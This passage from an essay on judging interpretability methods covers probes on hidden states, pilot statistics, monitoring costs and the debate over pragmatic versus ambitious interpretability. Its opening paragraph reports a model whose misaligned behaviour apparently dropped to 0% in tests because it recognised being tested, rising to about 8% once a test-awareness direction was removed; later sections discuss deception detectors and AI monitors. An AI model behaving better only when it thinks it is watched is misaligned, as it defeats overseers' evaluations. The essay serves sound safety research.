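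The same essay describes a case where the output wasn't enough. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. More realistic tests are hard to write, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model, so Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction linked to being tested from the hidden states. The rate rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind says that researchers need to check whether the direction itself contains something that causes misbehaviour, though it considers this unlikely.

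The room for improvement is the gap between the simple method's score and the best achievable score, which depends on the quality of the labels. Suppose a second person labels the users' questions independently and agrees with the first on 92% of them (another invented figure). The margin's 68% then leaves about 24 points, of which the probe gained 2. A stronger language model that reads the question is the first thing to try next, because it needs neither training labels nor access to the chatbot's weights. If the margin had scored 90%, the team could have stopped there, with only about 2 points left to gain.

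A few hundred labelled examples are enough for the pilot. The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the last token's hidden state at about 60% of the model's depth. The second is to fit another that also receives the simpler method's score, because the aim is to improve on that method. The false-premise study did not include this second regression. Only one of the probe and the margin was right on 128 of the 600 users' questions, and choosing the correct one each time would have given 80% accuracy across all the questions. A real combination won't get close to that, but it could be a few points more accurate than either alone, and it takes an hour to try.

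A pilot this small can detect only large gains. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 20 of 200 test questions, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the pilot can't reliably detect a true gain of 2 points. Failure at one layer doesn't rule out success at another, but published gains from the best layer range from about 2 to 16 points, mostly near the lower end for classification. If the pilot falls 10 points short, searching the other layers is unlikely to make up the difference.

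For the longer work, Google DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no early signs that it is. The team recommends at most one extension, with its own deadline, and a talk with someone outside the project when time runs out. Slow experiments need longer. It also helps to decide the smallest added value that would justify the system. At the deadline, researchers can stop if the whole 95% interval lies below that value. If the interval includes it, they can collect a fixed number of further examples once, and then decide based on the best estimate.

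Testing after every new batch of data and stopping at the first significant result makes false positives more likely. If a team compares two equally good methods at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, it will find a significant difference at least once about 14% of the time.

The controls come last because they take the most work. The gain over the simpler method must hold up under them, on new data and with the same labels available to both methods. A probe can pass every test against random networks and shuffled labels and still add nothing to a score the team already has.

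### What the analysis costs

The first requirement is access to the model's weights, so someone using a hosted model that returns only text can't do the analysis. An open model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory to hold its weights at 16 bits each. A smaller open model needs less hardware, but the results are about a different model.

Labels are often the largest expense when the target is rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are bad, a person reading at random must read 10,000 on average to find one, which takes 333 hours at two minutes each. Teams therefore write artificial examples or label whatever an existing monitor flags. A probe trained on such data may miss the same kinds of bad exchange that the writers or the monitor missed.

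Storage is as much of a problem here as in distillation. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, saving one layer's hidden states for every token of a million 500-token exchanges a day would take 4 terabytes daily. Saving one vector per exchange would take only 8 gigabytes. Computing the probe's score while the model runs and storing only that score takes the least space and best protects users' privacy.

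The overhead of recording intermediate layers depends heavily on the software. Yu and colleagues recorded seven vectors in every layer while models with 4 to 14 billion parameters generated text in batches. The standard hooks in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, added 34 to 60% overhead, while their own DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8%. But when they recorded everything at 325 points while the model was only reading prompts, DMI-Lib's overhead reached 575 to 726%, because the GPU produced data faster than the connection to main memory could carry it. A monitor with one linear probe needs only one recording point, so a slow prototype is a poor guide to the finished monitor's overhead.

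The team also has to retest the probe on labelled cases for every new version of the model. Barez and colleagues recommend the same for automated analyses of a model's internals used in safety work. The probe has to be useful enough to justify the set-up work before the next version makes it obsolete.

The largest loss can come from acting on a false explanation. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that finds no "deception circuit" after covering 30% of a model's computations. If the company feels reassured and switches off a text monitor, it is worse off than if it had never run the audit. The expected loss is roughly the chance that the explanation is wrong multiplied by the cost of acting on it. To use invented numbers, if a team plans a \$500,000 retraining run based on an explanation with a 20% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is \$100,000. An intervention experiment that halves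 the chance of error would be worth up to \$50,000.

### Five more detections a day

An invented service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are bad. A text monitor catches 80 of them. With a probe added, the system catches 85 at the same false-positive rate, so five more detections a day have to pay for the probe. If setting it up costs $F$, the model changes after $T$ days and the probe costs $r$ a day to run, each extra detection costs

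$$\frac{F/T + r}{5}.$$

With $F$ = \$60,000, $T$ = 180 and $r$ = \$250, the probe costs \$583 a day, or \$117 per extra detection. A service with a hundredth of the exchanges would have almost the same set-up cost but get only one extra detection every 20 days, so each would cost more than \$6,600.

Even at \$117, the probe may not be the cheapest way to get those five detections. Equal false-positive rates make the comparison fair, but the company can change the rate. Suppose the text monitor alone could catch 85 with a lower threshold, but with 500 more false alarms a day. If a person can check an alarm for \$1, the extra alarms would cost \$500 a day, which is less than the probe costs, but at \$2 an alarm the probe would be cheaper.

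The figure of five is also an estimate. To check it, the company can run both systems side by side and review only their alarms, so it doesn't have to find all 100 bad exchanges. If 8 bad exchanges are caught only by the new system on the first day and 3 only by the old one, the difference is 5, with a standard error of $\sqrt{11}$, or 3.3, and a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 11.5. After four days with the same proportions, the interval is roughly 1.8 to 8.3 a day. The cost per extra detection is then between \$70 and \$330, which may be precise enough for a decision.

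### A probe that only saves reading

A second service has the same traffic, but a strong language model reads every exchange. This costs \$0.002 per exchange, or \$2,000 a day, and catches 90 of the 100 bad ones. The company then adds a probe that scores every exchange first and passes only the highest-scoring 5% to the language model, whose cost falls to \$100 a day. The probe is useful here even if it detects nothing that the model would miss. Google's probes in Gemini save computation in a similar way.

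The drawback is that the probe filters out some bad exchanges before the reader sees them. Suppose it sends the reader 92 of the 100 bad exchanges. If the probe and the reader make their misses independently, the reader catches 90% of those 92, or about 83 instead of 90, so the company loses 7 detections a day. The loss could be anywhere from 0 to 8, depending on how often both miss the same exchanges. If the probe costs \$583 a day, as before, the company saves \$1,317 a day, or about \$190 for each lost detection. The filter isn't worth using if a missed exchange does more than \$190 of harm.

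The company could also spend some of the savings on a better reader. One that costs ten times as much per exchange and catches 97% of the bad exchanges it reads would find 89 of them. Together with the probe, it would cost \$1,583 a day, still less than the original \$2,000.

The right comparison for the probe here is another filter that takes little compute. If a classifier that counts words can get 90 of the 100 bad exchanges into its top 5%, using the hidden states brings only two more to the reader.

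Once the filter is running, its misses are hard to find. The 950,000 exchanges it holds back each day contain only 8 bad ones, so a random check of 10,000 would include a bad one about 8% of the time. A better method is to let the reader see everything for ten more days and record what the probe would have held back. The reader would catch about 900 bad exchanges. If the probe would have held back 72 of them, its miss rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 10%. This estimate still leaves out bad exchanges that the reader also misses.

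### The dispute over what is worthwhile

Both calculations assume that an analysis is worth what it adds to a task. Nanda and colleagues hold a position close to this, which they call pragmatic and base on their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed hidden states. The scores improved, but nobody could tell how a given reconstruction error affected the usefulness of the features. They learned more from tests on tasks, such as the one on harmful requests, where ordinary probes did better than sparse autoencoders.

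They now want research projects to include a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the real aim, and they want researchers to try simple methods on it first. The task can be about understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

A proxy can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the essay, objects that the essay gives researchers no way to notice when this has happened. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that responds only to open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The essay advises researchers to keep trying to disprove their own results and to test on different data. This is sound advice, but it mostly protects against failures someone has already thought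 of.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues for basic understanding. He compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Someone who knows why a safety method works also has a better chance of seeing when it will fail, including on future models that are very different from today's. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for.

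Gao does want to measure progress. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with those predicted from the explanations and checks whether the model still works as well. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he points out that the 2022 explanation of how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. He and his colleagues can now explain similarly complex behaviour with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in models they trained from scratch to be easy to interpret, and it is still a guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

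One commenter on Gao's post replies that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a fully reliable answer to a single question, the commenter argues, would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Google DeepMind's reply is that too many researchers already prefer undirected research, though it concedes that such research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to do it.

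Its essay also includes a counterexample to its two-week rule. A team supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic started with the question "What is the Assistant?" and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. The team then found a direction in the hidden states, which let them measure whether holding the model high along that direction makes it harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind attributes the team's success to good judgement and early access to new models. We also can't tell from one success how many similar projects failed.

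Counting detections misses some of the benefits of understanding a model. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain, and models that predict DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists any insight. A lender that has to justify its refusals gains nothing from a second detector with the same accuracy, but it could gain a lot from a correct explanation.

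Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the sceptical case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by following single molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can use an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. Their best point is that a short explanation keeps the general pattern but drops the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

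They also cite a poor track record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, researchers took months to find the components the model used for one task, and those components worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.

The argument from compression is strong against a complete explanation of a model, but most decisions don't need one. A single line can crash a million-line program, and one sentence is enough to identify that line. That sentence won't predict the next crash, so the point about unusual cases stands. On the track record, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that the returns were roughly nonexistent in May 2025, before Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5. But that work used a simple steering vector, and Hendrycks and Hiscott support steering. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons and using them to detect or change traits such as honesty,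 so they have no objection in principle to the probes in the two cases above.

The pragmatists and the sceptics would therefore give similar advice to a team deciding this year, which is to start with simple methods and keep whatever measurably helps. Gao's argument is about what research to fund over many years. It isn't a reason to run a monitor that catches nothing extra, and his research could still be worth funding even if a particular monitor isn't worth running. His argument would matter more to a company that wants a guarantee that its model has no hidden harmful behaviour. Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach for that purpose, but scores on the strictest tests are zero, so nobody can offer such a guarantee yet.

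### A one-page reporting form

The team should fill in the claim, the output and the baselines before the pilot, and the rest as results come in. Readers can also use the form to judge someone else's paper, where the rows for failures and layers tried are the most likely to stay empty. The right-hand column uses the false-premise team's invented results.

| Item | What to enter | The false-premise team's entry |
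|---|---|---|
| Claim | One of the five claims, with the type of reader | A linear probe detects false premises better from layer 20 than a threshold does from the output |
| Output compared against | Text, next-token distribution or last hidden state | The logits of "yes" and "no" when the chatbot is asked about the premise |
| Baselines | Each method, its score and the labels it received | Written answer, no labels: 57%. Bag of words, same labels: 65%. Margin with a threshold fitted on the same labels: 68% |
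| Controls | Each control and its result | Shuffled labels: 50%. Random labels per template: 89%, against 92% for the real task. Best of 100 random networks: 77%, against 81% on unseen templates |
| Layers tried | Every layer, token and type of probe, including those abandoned, and how the team chose | 32 layers, one token, linear probes; layer chosen on validation data |
| Effect with interval | The gain over the best baseline on new data | 70% against 68% on 600 users' questions: +2 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +5.7 |
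| Failures | Where it did worse, and what nobody tested | Accuracy fell from 92% on a random split to 70% on users' questions. Not tested: probe and margin combined, a stronger text reader, fine-tuning, interventions |
| Permitted wording | The strongest sentence that the other rows support | "False premises can be decoded from layer 20 with labelled data. We have no good evidence that this works better than using the output probabilities." |
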